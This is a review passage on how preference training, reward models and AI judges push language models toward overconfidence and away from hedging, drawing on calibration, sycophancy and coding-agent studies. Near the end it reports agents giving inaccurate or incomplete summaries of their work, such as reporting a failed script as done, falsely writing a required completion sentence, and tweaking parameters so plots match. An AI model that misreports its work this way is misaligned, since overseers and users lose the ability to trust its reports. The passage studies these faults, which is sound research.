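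Worded hedges are different because raters did see them, but a reward model may still penalise the hedge itself only because hedges tended to accompany poor answers. Fein and colleagues found some support for this. Deleting a single direction from each model's internal representation of the text removed nearly all of the penalty without lowering average accuracy on RewardBench 2, so the models could evidently rank answers well without the penalty.

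The three Skywork models share a training pipeline but started from different language models, and their correlations between preferred confidence and correctness range from 0.07 to 0.35. If the ratings alone determined how a reward model treats confidence, these correlations should have been much closer. Size probably explains some of the difference, since the model with the lowest correlation has 0.6 billion parameters and the other two have 8 billion.

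Some preference labels come from language models rather than people. GPT-4 labelled the responses in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. A reward model trained on such data could inherit a bias against expressing doubt, but the fifteen models that Leng and colleagues tested give this idea little support. UltraRM, which came out of the UltraFeedback project, had the weakest preference for high confidence scores, at about 55 per cent. It was also among the worst at distinguishing chosen answers from rejected ones, so this result is weak evidence.

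### AI judges in place of raters

Developers increasingly use AI judges, language models prompted to grade an answer or pick the better of two. If these judges penalise hedges too, replacing human raters with them won't remove the bias.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that tests whether an LLM judge's verdict depends on how confidently an answer is worded. Its first part contains 2,000 answers to factual questions. GPT-4o inserted phrases expressing certainty (strengtheners) or doubt (weakeners) into each answer, and people checked that the results sounded natural. The judge is given the question, a reference answer and the answer to grade, and decides only whether that answer is correct. In the second part, the judge picks between a right and a wrong response to each of 823 instructions, without a reference answer.

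| Judge | Accepts right answers from GPT-4, plain | The same answers, hedged | Picks right response over wrong, both plain | The same, with only the right response hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

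GPT-4-turbo on the factual questions is the only exception to the pattern. The result for GPT-4o is the most surprising, because it was given the correct answer and still rejected a further 19 per cent of GPT-4's right answers when they contained a hedge. The increase in rejections was smaller for right answers from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, at 6.6 points.

Some of the hedged answers may have deserved their lower scores. One example in the benchmark begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then names the character and the actor without reservation. A judge could fairly object that this answer contradicts itself, or treat its opening as a refusal, but neither reason justifies marking down a mild "I think".

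People did much better at the same task. Nine annotators, three for each type of wording, graded 100 answers with the reference answer available. They were right 87.3 per cent of the time on both plain and strengthened answers, and 87.0 per cent on hedged ones. They agreed somewhat less about the hedged answers (0.68, against 0.79 for plain ones, where 1 is perfect agreement). The sample is small, and preference raters rarely have a reference answer. Still, the result suggests that people who can see whether an answer is right mostly ignore the hedge, as one would expect if raters rely on tone because they lack anything better.

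AI judges also seem to penalise hedging more when they have less to go on. With hedged responses, Llama-3-70B lost 3 points when it had a reference answer and 16.5 when it had to work out for itself which of two responses was right. In a third test, it compared responses from a stronger and a weaker OpenAI model, where both, one or neither might be correct. It favoured the stronger model 58.6 per cent of the time, but only 22.8 per cent after hedges were added to that model's responses, a loss of nearly 36 points. The tasks differ, so the three losses aren't strictly comparable. Open comparisons like the last are the closest to ordinary preference labelling.

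All five judges are now old. Larger models were generally less sensitive to hedges, so current ones may do better. That isn't certain, because GPT-4o had trouble with the factual questions.

A related worry is that self-praise could raise an answer's reward score. Leng and colleagues came close to testing this, because their instruction asked for confidence in the "accuracy or helpfulness" of the response. A confidence rating of 10 after advice on cleaning a car is in effect a claim that the advice is good, and the reward models usually gave higher scores to responses with such claims.

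*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* found that adding a strengthener such as "very confidently" to the right response made all five AI judges less likely to pick it. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.3 to 90.9 per cent, and Llama-3-8B's from 77.0 to 67.4. But a strengthener expresses certainty about a fact, and neither experiment included an answer with praise for its own quality, such as "this solution handles every edge case", which is closer to what a coding agent writes when it reports on a finished task.

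## What preference training does to a model's stated confidence

Reward models' bias towards answers that sound sure raises the stated confidence of the models trained against them, sometimes by a point or two and sometimes to the top of the scale. The trained models' internal probabilities shift more consistently, but training stages that use no human ratings shift them in the same direction.

### How a small preference grows

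The formula for the ideal solution of preference training follows from the quantity that training maximises:

average reward − λ × average of log(new probability / old probability)

where λ is the weight of the penalty and both averages run over the answers the new model writes. At the best solution, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total, so r − λ × log(new probability / old probability) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

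new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r / λ)

The β of Shapira and colleagues is 1/λ. (Papers on DPO usually write β for the penalty weight itself, so the letter can have opposite meanings in different papers.)

In HH-RLHF, raters preferred answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question in 43 per cent of comparisons with otherwise evenly matched answers. A reward model that learned this rate exactly would score the unhedged answer higher by ln(57/43), or 0.282. If the KL penalty coefficient λ is 0.1, training divides the odds of a hedged answer by e^(0.282/0.1), or about 17. A model that hedged in 30 per cent of its answers before training would then hedge in about 2.5 per cent.

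Training divides the odds of a hedge by the same number whether the answer is right or wrong. Suppose the starting model hedged in half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones. After training, it would hedge in 5.6 per cent of the wrong answers and 0.7 per cent of the right ones. A hedge would still be a useful warning, but 94 per cent of the wrong answers would have no hedge, up from 50 per cent before training.

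The calculation assumes that the two answers differ only in the hedge, that the reward gap is the same for every question, and that training reaches the ideal solution. None of these assumptions holds exactly. The 57 to 43 split also includes evasive answers, so the reward gap for a mild "I think" is probably smaller.

Real training also stops well short of the ideal solution. In their PPO runs, Leng and colleagues set the penalty weight at 0.05 for one model and 0.01 for another. With a gap of 0.282, the formula predicts that hedges would fall from 30 per cent of answers to about one in 650 at 0.05, and would essentially vanish at 0.01. But those runs made a single pass over about 20,000 prompts, which is too little training to reach those levels. The formula therefore gives the direction and limit of the change, but how far a given model moves has to be measured.

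### Stated confidence before and after training

Leng and colleagues first compared the 0-to-10 confidence scores of two SFT models with those of their preference-trained successors, all released by other developers. The SFT models' scores varied fairly widely, while those of the models trained with PPO or DPO were mostly high.

They then trained their own models from SFT checkpoints and tested them on six datasets, with and without step-by-step reasoning. For Llama3-8B, the PPO version had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the SFT version in nine of the twelve comparisons, although they write that PPO made calibration worse. With DPO on Mistral-7B, ECE rose in six comparisons and fell in six.

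ECE can fall even as a model grows more confident, if its accuracy rises faster. When a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so its average confidence equals ECE plus accuracy. The last three columns of this table show this calculation for Llama3-8B's answers without reasoning.

| Dataset | Accuracy, SFT → PPO | ECE, SFT → PPO | Implied confidence, SFT | Implied confidence, PPO | Implied confidence, PPO with confidence prompts |
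|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 12.2% → 11.0% | 0.861 → 0.884 | 98.3% | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| SciQ (science exams) | 87.3% → 91.1% | 0.093 → 0.068 | 96.6% | 97.9% | 100.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 71.8% → 76.4% | 0.208 → 0.173 | 92.6% | 93.7% | 99.7% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 41.1% → 46.5% | 0.461 → 0.425 | 87.3% | 89.0% | 98.8% |
| Object counting | 48.3% → 49.1% | 0.505 → 0.508 | 98.8% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
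| Professional knowledge | 48.0% → 50.5% | 0.431 → 0.408 | 91.1% | 91.2% | 99.6% |

Ordinary PPO raised implied confidence on all six datasets, whether or not the model reasoned first, but never by more than 2.3 points. The SFT model was already badly overconfident. On GSM8K, it got 12 per cent of the answers right, but its average confidence was about 98 per cent. These confidence figures are approximate because they are too high if a model is underconfident at some confidence levels. This is more likely for the SFT model, whose scores are more spread out, so the true increase may be somewhat larger.

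The last column comes from a comparison that Leng and colleagues ran as a control for one of their corrections. It is the best evidence that a biased reward model can change stated confidence. Ordinary PPO used prompts that never asked for a confidence score, so the reward model had no such scores to evaluate, and any change in stated confidence was a side effect. In the control run, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence score. Both runs used the same starting model and the same reward model, which favoured high confidence even on rejected answers.

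After this training, the model stated almost complete confidence in nearly everything. Its confidence scores also stopped separating right answers from wrong ones. AUROC was 0.50 on SciQ and 0.51 on CommonsenseQA, compared with 0.65 and 0.58 after ordinary PPO.

The same change had a much smaller effect on Mistral-7B. On GSM8K, SciQ and CommonsenseQA without reasoning, its implied confidence rose by no more than 2 points from the SFT model to the control run. Its training used a penalty five times as heavy and a learning rate one fifth as high, either of which would keep the model closer to its starting point. The base model and the reward model also differed, so the comparison can't show which of these differences mattered.

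There is less evidence on wording. Zhou and colleagues compared three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, which they classify as a base, an SFT and a preference-trained model. When asked to express their certainty, the base and SFT models used more weakeners than strengtheners, while the preference-trained model used more strengtheners. The researchers found a similar reversal between Meta's LLaMA-2 base models and the chat versions, but the chat versions had gone through both SFT and preference training, so only the GPT-3 comparison points to preference training specifically. However, the smallest LLaMA-2 chat model and Anthropic's Claude Instant still used more weakeners than strengtheners.

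### Why stated confidence can beat internal probabilities

Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that the internal probabilities of large pretrained models could be well calibrated. They also looked briefly at preference-trained models. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 included calibration curves, which plot accuracy against confidence, from before and after post-training. The model's probabilities matched its accuracy less well after post-training.

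Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found much the same in *Just Ask for Calibration* when they compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-70B. They then tested whether a trained model's stated confidence could be better calibrated than its probabilities. Companies often don't release their models' probabilities, so the researchers estimated them by asking each question ten times and counting how often the most common answer came up. Separately, they asked the model for one guess and the probability that it was correct.

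| Model | ECE on TriviaQA, sampled → stated | ECE on SciQ, sampled → stated | ECE on TruthfulQA, sampled → stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 → 0.068 | 0.256 → 0.234 | 0.451 → 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 → 0.024 | 0.219 → 0.201 | 0.445 → 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 → 0.049 | 0.216 → 0.265 | 0.432 → 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 → 0.072 | 0.181 → 0.204 | 0.409 → 0.345 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 → 0.071 | 0.266 → 0.196 | 0.405 → 0.386 |

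Stated confidence had the lower error in twelve of the fifteen comparisons. Asking for four guesses with a probability for each often lowered the error further, and brought ChatGPT's error on SciQ down to 0.065.

Tian and colleagues compared two measures of confidence in models that had already been through preference training, but didn't test the same models' stated confidence before that training. Training could have made both measures worse, so Ulmer and colleagues go too far when they summarise the result as showing that stated confidence becomes better calibrated after preference training.

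Suppose that, on each of a set of questions, a model gives one answer 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent of the time, and that the more common answer is right on 60 per cent of the questions. The model's probabilities are then well calibrated. Suppose also that the reward model prefers the more common answer by the same gap of 0.282, whether or not it is right. Under the amplification formula with λ at 0.1, the trained model gives that answer 96 per cent of the time, so its probabilities are overconfident by 36 points. If it writes "Confidence: 9", its stated confidence is overconfident by 30 points. An SFT version that wrote "Confidence: 8" would have been overconfident by 20 points.

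Tian and colleagues give a similar explanation for why preference training makes a model's probabilities less well calibrated. Pretraining teaches a model to match how often different answers occur, whereas reinforcement learning shifts probability towards the most preferred answers. Rewarding detail or good formatting could also cause this shift, even if raters didn't dislike hedging.

Better-calibrated confidence scores aren't always better for telling right answers from wrong ones. Tian and colleagues also measured how accurate the remaining answers are as one drops the less confident ones. By this measure, Llama-2-70B-Chat's stated confidence did worse than its sampled probabilities on TriviaQA (0.79 against 0.87) and SciQ (0.65 against 0.71), even though the stated confidence had lower calibration error on both.

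### Newer models, stage by stage

Recent work has repeated the comparison on newer open models, mostly with internal probabilities. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 factual questions to five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Mistral, Qwen and LLaMA families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They measured a model's confidence in an answer as the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and counted the wrong answers in which confidence was 95 per cent or more. These confident errors were 10 to 35 times as common in the tuned models as in the base models. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.02–0.10 in the base models to 0.26–0.40 in the tuned ones.

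The multiples are rough because the paper's results are inconsistent. For Qwen3-8B, confident errors rose from 50 to 1,768 in one comparison and from 92 to 924 in another. The results also differ on whether tuning raised or lowered accuracy, but confident errors rose in every comparison.

A test on Tülu 3 is more informative about cause. Tülu 3 is a version of LLaMA-3.1-8B whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. The last stage, often called RLVR, is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

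| Checkpoint | Right, with confidence of 95% or more | Wrong, with confidence of 95% or more | Share of these confident answers that are wrong | Spread of first-token probabilities (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4% | 3.63 |
| After SFT | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8% | 2.82 |
| After DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 12% | 2.15 |
| After RLVR | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13% | 1.94 |

The fourth column is derived from the second and third. A calibrated model should be wrong in at most 5 per cent of the answers to which it assigns at least 95 per cent confidence. The base model met that standard, but the final model was wrong in far more than 5 per cent of such answers.

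Confident errors rose at every stage, from 63 to 258 with SFT, to 621 with DPO and to 852 with RLVR, so DPO, the preference stage, added a little under half of the total increase. But SFT had the largest effect on entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible first words, and DPO had the second largest. The order of the stages may also matter, since each started from the model the previous one produced.

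The researchers also tested Zephyr, a Mistral-7B model trained with SFT and then DPO. Confident errors rose from 13 after SFT to 655 after DPO. Part of that increase is an artefact of sentence length and style, because the SFT model put its answers in sentences whose ordinary words lowered the average probability. But first-token entropy, which length can't affect, also fell from 1.98 to 0.70. Zephyr's preference data came from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, so these changes didn't require human raters to prefer confident answers.

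*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found the same sharpening during training, with entropy falling steadily as a small SFT model, Pythia 2.8B, was optimised against ArmoRM. This reward model strongly favours high scores when the prompt asks for a confidence score. The experiment didn't measure the model's stated confidence, so it can't show whether ArmoRM's bias towards high scores contributed to the fall in entropy.

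Not every training stage makes confidence less informative. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) examined models that write out their reasoning. After reinforcement learning, confidence was the best guide to which finished chains of reasoning to trust. After SFT, it was particularly useful for deciding when to stop a chain early. After on-policy distillation, higher confidence went with wrong answers, so filtering by it made the combined answer worse.

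### Causes that need no raters

Right-or-wrong grading encourages models to guess. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a 2025 argument by Kalai and colleagues that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Guessing therefore scores better on average than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right. If that chance is 20 per cent on each of 100 questions, guessing earns 20 points on average and abstaining earns none.

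Penalizing wrong answers can make abstaining the better choice. If a wrong answer loses k points, a guess that is right with probability p earns p − k × (1 − p) on average, which beats abstaining only when p is above k / (1 + k). The model should therefore abstain when its chance of being right is below 50 per cent if the penalty is 1, or below 75 per cent if the penalty is 3. At a penalty of 1, the 100 guesses would lose 60 points.

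The argument about right-or-wrong grading explains why models guess instead of abstaining, but not why they guess without expressing doubt. A grader that checks only the date gives the same mark to "1869" and "I think it was 1869, but I'm not certain", and adding "Confidence: 3" or "Confidence: 9" doesn't change the mark. Raters and reward models do react to these additions, so the two explanations predict different behavior. A model shaped only by right-or-wrong grading should rarely say "I don't know", but could still hedge freely.

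Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks uses this kind of grading as its reward. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that confidence rose and overconfidence got worse during such training on mathematics. Every base model it tested already had an ECE above 0.3 before the training. The base models in Huang and colleagues' test were much better calibrated on factual questions, so a base model's calibration evidently depends on the task and on how one measures confidence.

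SFT could teach overconfidence by example. If the example answers state facts the model doesn't know, it learns to state things as fact whether or not it knows them. Ulmer and colleagues counted markers of certainty in 10,000 examples from each of four SFT datasets. Strengtheners outnumbered weakeners in Aya, OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat, but not in Tülu 3. Most of the markers were neutral or ambiguous in every dataset except Aya. Tülu's confident errors still quadrupled during SFT, so a surplus of strengtheners can't be the whole explanation.

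But SFT can also improve calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same data, which combined seven benchmark tasks with versions in which the model judged its own answers. AUROC was 0.88 after SFT, 0.81 after reinforcement learning and 0.79 after DPO. ECE after SFT was only 0.03. The model had already been through reinforcement learning before the experiment, so SFT seems to have repaired some earlier damage. This is compatible with the Tülu result, because the training data here covered the same tasks as the test and included practice in self-evaluation, while Tülu's SFT data were a general mix and the test asked about obscure facts.

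Some of a model's habits in stating confidence may come from pretraining. Ulmer and colleagues found that the number 100 is especially common among percentages in newspaper text, where people say they are "100 per cent" sure of things, while 50 is more common in books and on Reddit. Confidence markers that were frequent in their text collections also tended to be frequent in commercial models' answers, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.53. They don't know whether the models trained on those collections, and a model that writes normal English would show some correlation anyway.

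Finally, the chat format itself raises confidence. Huang and colleagues gave three instruction-tuned models the same plain prompts as their base versions, without the markers that set up a conversation. For LLaMA-3-8B, confident errors rose from 18 in the base model to 637 in the tuned model with the chat format, but only to 108 without it. Removing the format eliminated 85 per cent of the increase for that model, 66 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 49 per cent for Mistral-7B. Huang and colleagues conclude that changes to the model's parameters explain most of the increase, but these results seem less clear-cut. The format isn't an independent cause, since training presumably taught the models to behave differently in a chat, but it seems to trigger much of the effect.

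One possible reason for tuned models' overconfidence is that a chat marks some text as the model's own. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), who found that tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

Comparing successive checkpoints can't show what causes a change in stated confidence, because each stage changes the data, the method and the amount of training at once. A better experiment would start several training runs from the same SFT model and vary one of these factors at a time.

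| Training run | What a rise in confidence would point to |
|---|---|
| DPO on human preference pairs as collected | The combined effect of ratings and optimisation |
| DPO on a subset of pairs in which hedged answers win half the time | Something other than raters' treatment of hedges |
| DPO on the same pairs with the labels shuffled | The optimisation method itself |
| More SFT, on the chosen answers only | Imitation of the answers' tone |
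| Reinforcement learning with 0 for both wrong answers and "I don't know" | Right-or-wrong grading |
| The same, with wrong answers costing 1 point | Reinforcement learning even when guessing doesn't always pay |

If raters' dislike of doubt is the main cause, training on the preference pairs as collected should raise the model's confidence far more than training on the balanced pairs. If both raise it equally, ratings of hedges matter little. If training on shuffled labels also raises confidence, much of the effect blamed on human preferences comes from the optimiser.

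The researchers would need to record token probabilities, stated confidence and hedges in ordinary answers, since these can change independently. They would also have to prevent gains in accuracy from hiding a rise in confidence, as happened with ECE in the PPO runs. They could do this by comparing only questions on which the model gives the same answer before and after training. Repeating each run a few times would show how much the results vary by chance.

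Two existing experiments cover parts of this, but neither varies how human raters treated hedges. The PPO run with confidence prompts isolates what happens when a biased reward model scores confidence, and *Know When You're Wrong* compares three training methods on the same data. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced high stated confidence to a small set of model components that respond little to whether the answer is correct. It proposes comparing pretrained, SFT and preference-trained checkpoints to find out when those components form. If the base model already has them, preference training would be strengthening an existing tendency rather than creating one.

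### Training that makes models back down

Preference training can also produce too little confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites Sharma and colleagues for evidence that preference training can increase sycophancy. In 2023, the researchers tested assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When users challenged them, the assistants admitted to mistakes they hadn't made. They also repeated users' errors and slanted their feedback towards what the user seemed to want.

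The ratings could explain both faults. In Anthropic's preference data, the researchers found that agreement with the user's beliefs strongly predicted whether raters chose an answer. Assertiveness and truthfulness also predicted their choices. If the user hasn't expressed a view, an answer can be assertive without contradicting them. Once the user objects, holding firm means disagreeing, so the preferences for assertiveness and agreement conflict. A model trained on such ratings could plausibly state a wrong date without hesitation and then abandon a correct one as soon as the user doubts it.

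Preference ratings only partly explain sycophancy. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when preference training began, and only some forms of sycophancy increased during that training. Picking the answers that Claude 2's preference model scored highest increased biased feedback but reduced other forms of sycophancy.

High stated confidence at the start of a conversation doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its answer. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) subjected models to several rounds of persuasion and tracked their confidence on a scale from 0 to 5. When a model changed its answer, its confidence had usually declined over the preceding rounds, and answers that began with lower confidence were more likely to change. In 12 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, asking for a confidence score made the model easier to persuade. For Qwen 2.5-72B, asking for a score reduced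 the share of answers that survived persuasion by 6 to 25 percentage points in every condition tested.

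## How far current models overstate their abilities and their work

Most experiments on the effects of preference training use small open models, because researchers need to control the training. Outsiders can only measure the results of training in large commercial models. They have asked models to predict whether they will succeed at a task and to judge whether finished work is correct, and they have compared agents' reports with what the agents did. Models overstate their abilities or their work in all three situations, but how much depends heavily on the model, the difficulty of the task and the wording of the question.

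### Predictions before a task

Barkan and colleagues asked models to predict their success on 1,140 Python tasks. For models with hidden reasoning, they set its budget to zero so that the models couldn't solve a task before making their prediction. They ranked the models within each family by general ability. Overconfidence fell with each step up the ranking among Anthropic's Claude models, but showed no trend among OpenAI's GPT models or Meta's Llama models. The Claude models also got better with ability at telling which tasks they could solve, but they started low, and most were still worse at it than several GPT and Llama models.

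Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, put the same question to agents that work through a computer's command line, configuring systems, repairing code and processing data. They compared GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with downloadable weights, with two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B. Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training for this kind of work. Each model made 32 attempts at every task in two benchmarks, TBLite and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1. Adding the overconfidence gap to the success rate gives the approximate prediction:

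| Model | TBLite: success | Gap (points) | Prediction | Terminal-Bench 2.1: success | Gap (points) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 | 86% | 62% | 15 | 77% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 | 77% | 32% | 24 | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 | 80% | 22% | 41 | 63% |

On TBLite, the models' predicted success rates all lie between 77 and 86 per cent, while their actual rates range from 42 to 73 per cent. Because the predictions vary much less than the results, a small gap between the two is partly a sign of a capable model. A model that succeeds 73 per cent of the time can't overestimate its success rate by more than 27 points. GLM-5.2's gap is 48 per cent of the maximum possible given its success rate, compared with 49 per cent for Tmax-9B and 66 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B. By this measure, GLM-5.2, the large model, overestimates itself about as much as Tmax-9B.

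The same caution applies to the Claude trend. But the GPT and Llama models also grew more capable without becoming less overconfident, so greater ability can't fully explain the trend in Claude models.

On the harder benchmark, all three models lowered their predictions by almost as much as their success rates fell, with a difference of only 2 or 3 points. Their predictions were much less accurate on some individual tasks. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88 per cent success rate on a task that involved authentication over a web connection. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

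### When failure costs money

In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether inflated estimates lead models to make poor choices. They offered models a series of nine contracts, each for one coding task. A success earned 1 dollar, a failure lost 1 dollar and declining earned nothing, so to maximise its average earnings a model should accept whenever its chance of success is above one half. The researchers chose the contracts so that a model had a 50 per cent chance of being able to do each one. Accepting every contract therefore earned nothing on average, while accepting only those it could complete would have earned an average of 50 cents per contract offered. A model that estimated its chance of success at 80 per cent on each contract would predict an average gain of 60 cents and accept them all.

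The models saw how their earlier contracts had turned out, and some learned from them. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of them, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates and continued to earn roughly nothing. After nine contracts, every model still predicted success more than half the time.

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models chose approximately rationally given their estimates, and that the problem was the estimates. For Sonnet 3.5, this explanation requires some risk aversion, because the model became much choosier while its stated estimates fell only a little. Sonnet 3.5 may instead have written higher estimates than the ones its choices depended on. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because the researchers inferred each model's attitude to risk from the estimates it stated. This matters here because a preference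 for high confidence scores in training might inflate the numbers a model writes more than it affects its decisions.

In a third experiment, ten models gave a new estimate after every step of a longer coding task. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident on average, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about the problem. Four of the ten models were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end than at the first step; the other six were not. Models that reason before answering did no better than the others.

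### Judging finished code

Kaddour and colleagues had a model review code changes made by an agent built on the same model. The reviews covered 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes that affect four files on average. In one version, they asked the reviewer only to assess the change, and in another, they told it to look for bugs first.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
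|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted success, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted success, bug search (approximate) | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Fall in estimate for correct changes (points) | 11 | 5 | 8 |
| Fall in estimate for failed changes (points) | 12 | 18 | 16 |
| AUROC, ordinary review → bug search | 0.58 → 0.55 | 0.51 → 0.57 | 0.55 → 0.64 |

The third row is derived from the first two rows and the decreases shown below it. Even after searching for bugs, each model overestimated its success by at least 20 points.

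Across all models and methods, 62 per cent of the estimates for failed attempts were 70 per cent or higher, while only 11 per cent of the estimates for successful ones were below 30 per cent. Estimates that run high whatever the outcome would produce this difference, so it doesn't by itself show that the models are especially bad at recognising failure. In the ordinary reviews, the estimates for correct and failed changes overlapped almost completely, so a user couldn't have found the failures by looking for low estimates.

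The reviewers could read the code but not run it. These gaps may not apply to an agent that runs the tests before reporting, because it has better evidence, but they do apply where no suitable test exists.

Seeing the finished code may have made the models' estimates worse. Kaddour and colleagues also asked for predictions based only on the task description and the original code. AUROC was slightly higher for all three models with these predictions (0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex, against 0.58 when it had seen the change), though with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. In one case, the model first gave a 45 per cent chance of success because the task depended on a technical name it couldn't look up. After it saw a tidy-looking change, it raised its estimate to 82 per cent, but the change failed. The researchers suggest that plausible code distracts from the difficulty of the task.

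In a more extreme example from *Blind Spots*, Qwen3.5-9B estimated that it had an 18 per cent chance of solving a task, which it then solved once in 32 attempts. When Suvarna and colleagues had it judge those attempts, it scored 31 of them as successes.

### Why looking for bugs helped

An ordinary review encourages the model to look for reasons why a code change is right. In one task, a library website had to include a new identifier in its search results. The ordinary reviewer saw that the change added the identifier to a list of fields, as was done for similar identifiers, and estimated an 85 per cent chance that the change worked. The reviewer told to find bugs followed the data further, found that a later function would still leave the identifier out, and estimated 25 per cent. The change failed. Overall, ordinary reviews gave 72 per cent of failed changes an estimate of 70 per cent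 or more, while bug searches gave 45 per cent of them an estimate that high.

But an instruction to look for problems could also lower every estimate by the same amount, which would improve calibration whenever estimates are too high without helping to identify which changes are wrong. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell almost equally, by 11 points for correct changes and 12 for failed ones. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell further when the change was wrong, so these models seem to have found real faults. The evidence is suggestive at best, because differences of that size could arise by chance (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude).

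For GPT-5.2-Codex, statistical rescaling worked better than the bug search. The method, Platt scaling, takes tasks with known outcomes and fits a curve:

corrected probability = sigmoid(a + b × original estimate)

After rescaling, the expected calibration error was only 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search, which also cost more than twice as much per change. But the original estimates barely differ between correct and failed changes, so the rescaling curve is nearly flat and most rescaled estimates are close to 35 per cent, the model's overall success rate.

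Kaddour and colleagues also tested whether models favour their own work. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own changes 23 points higher than those of a model from another company, but Gemini rated GPT's changes 19 points higher than its own. The estimates were too high whichever model made them and whichever model wrote the code, so self-preference can't be the main cause. Part of what looks like overconfidence is a tendency to overrate code in general.

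How much models overstate their abilities also depends on what they are asked to rate. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete 38 kinds of task and then rate their confidence, their effort and five other aspects of the attempt from 1 to 10. Effort ratings gave less optimistic forecasts than confidence ratings, and they were the best guide to which answers were wrong more often than any other rating. On average, the best of the seven ratings beat confidence by 7 to 10 points of AUROC, although this margin is somewhat inflated because the best rating was chosen after seeing the results.

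### What agents report without being asked

When an agent finishes a job, it usually writes a summary rather than giving a probability. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay by AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, describes how such summaries mislead. It draws mainly on his use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on long tasks with little supervision.

In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits, and to let users interrupt the program at various points. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program still used the old ones. The agent also didn't add the interruption points or do any testing. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In its summary, the agent described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions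 for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually converted the program, it said it hadn't.

Another agent ran a script to set up new computers, got error messages, but reported that the task was done. A third agent built a set of multi-step questions and showed a neatly formatted sample without mentioning that the questions gave away one of the intermediate answers. The agent identified the problem as soon as Greenblatt asked whether there were any issues. He writes that he almost never sees an agent volunteer that it may have done a poor job.

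Most of these summaries mislead by leaving things out. The clearest false statements came from a safeguard Greenblatt built, which let the agent stop only by writing a fixed sentence saying it had completed the task and gone through a checklist. The agent sometimes wrote the sentence when it wasn't true.

If models readily admit gaps when asked, a test that asks them directly will make them look honest, even though a user who reads only the summary is misled. But a quick admission doesn't prove that the agent had noticed the flaw when it wrote its summary. The question may have prompted a search that the agent hadn't made before, as the instruction to find bugs did for Kaddour's reviewers. The script is stronger evidence that the agent had noticed, because the error messages were in the output it had received.

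Greenblatt's account describes one person's experience and gives no counts, and he says his unusual tasks probably make the faults both more common and more visible. Others have reported similar faults. In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, one reader quotes the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz, who wrote a paper with Claude's help. Schwartz found that Claude had adjusted parameters to make plots match, left out one source of uncertainty as too large, and smoothed the resulting curve. When he asked it to check for mistakes, it found none.

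### Objections to the charge

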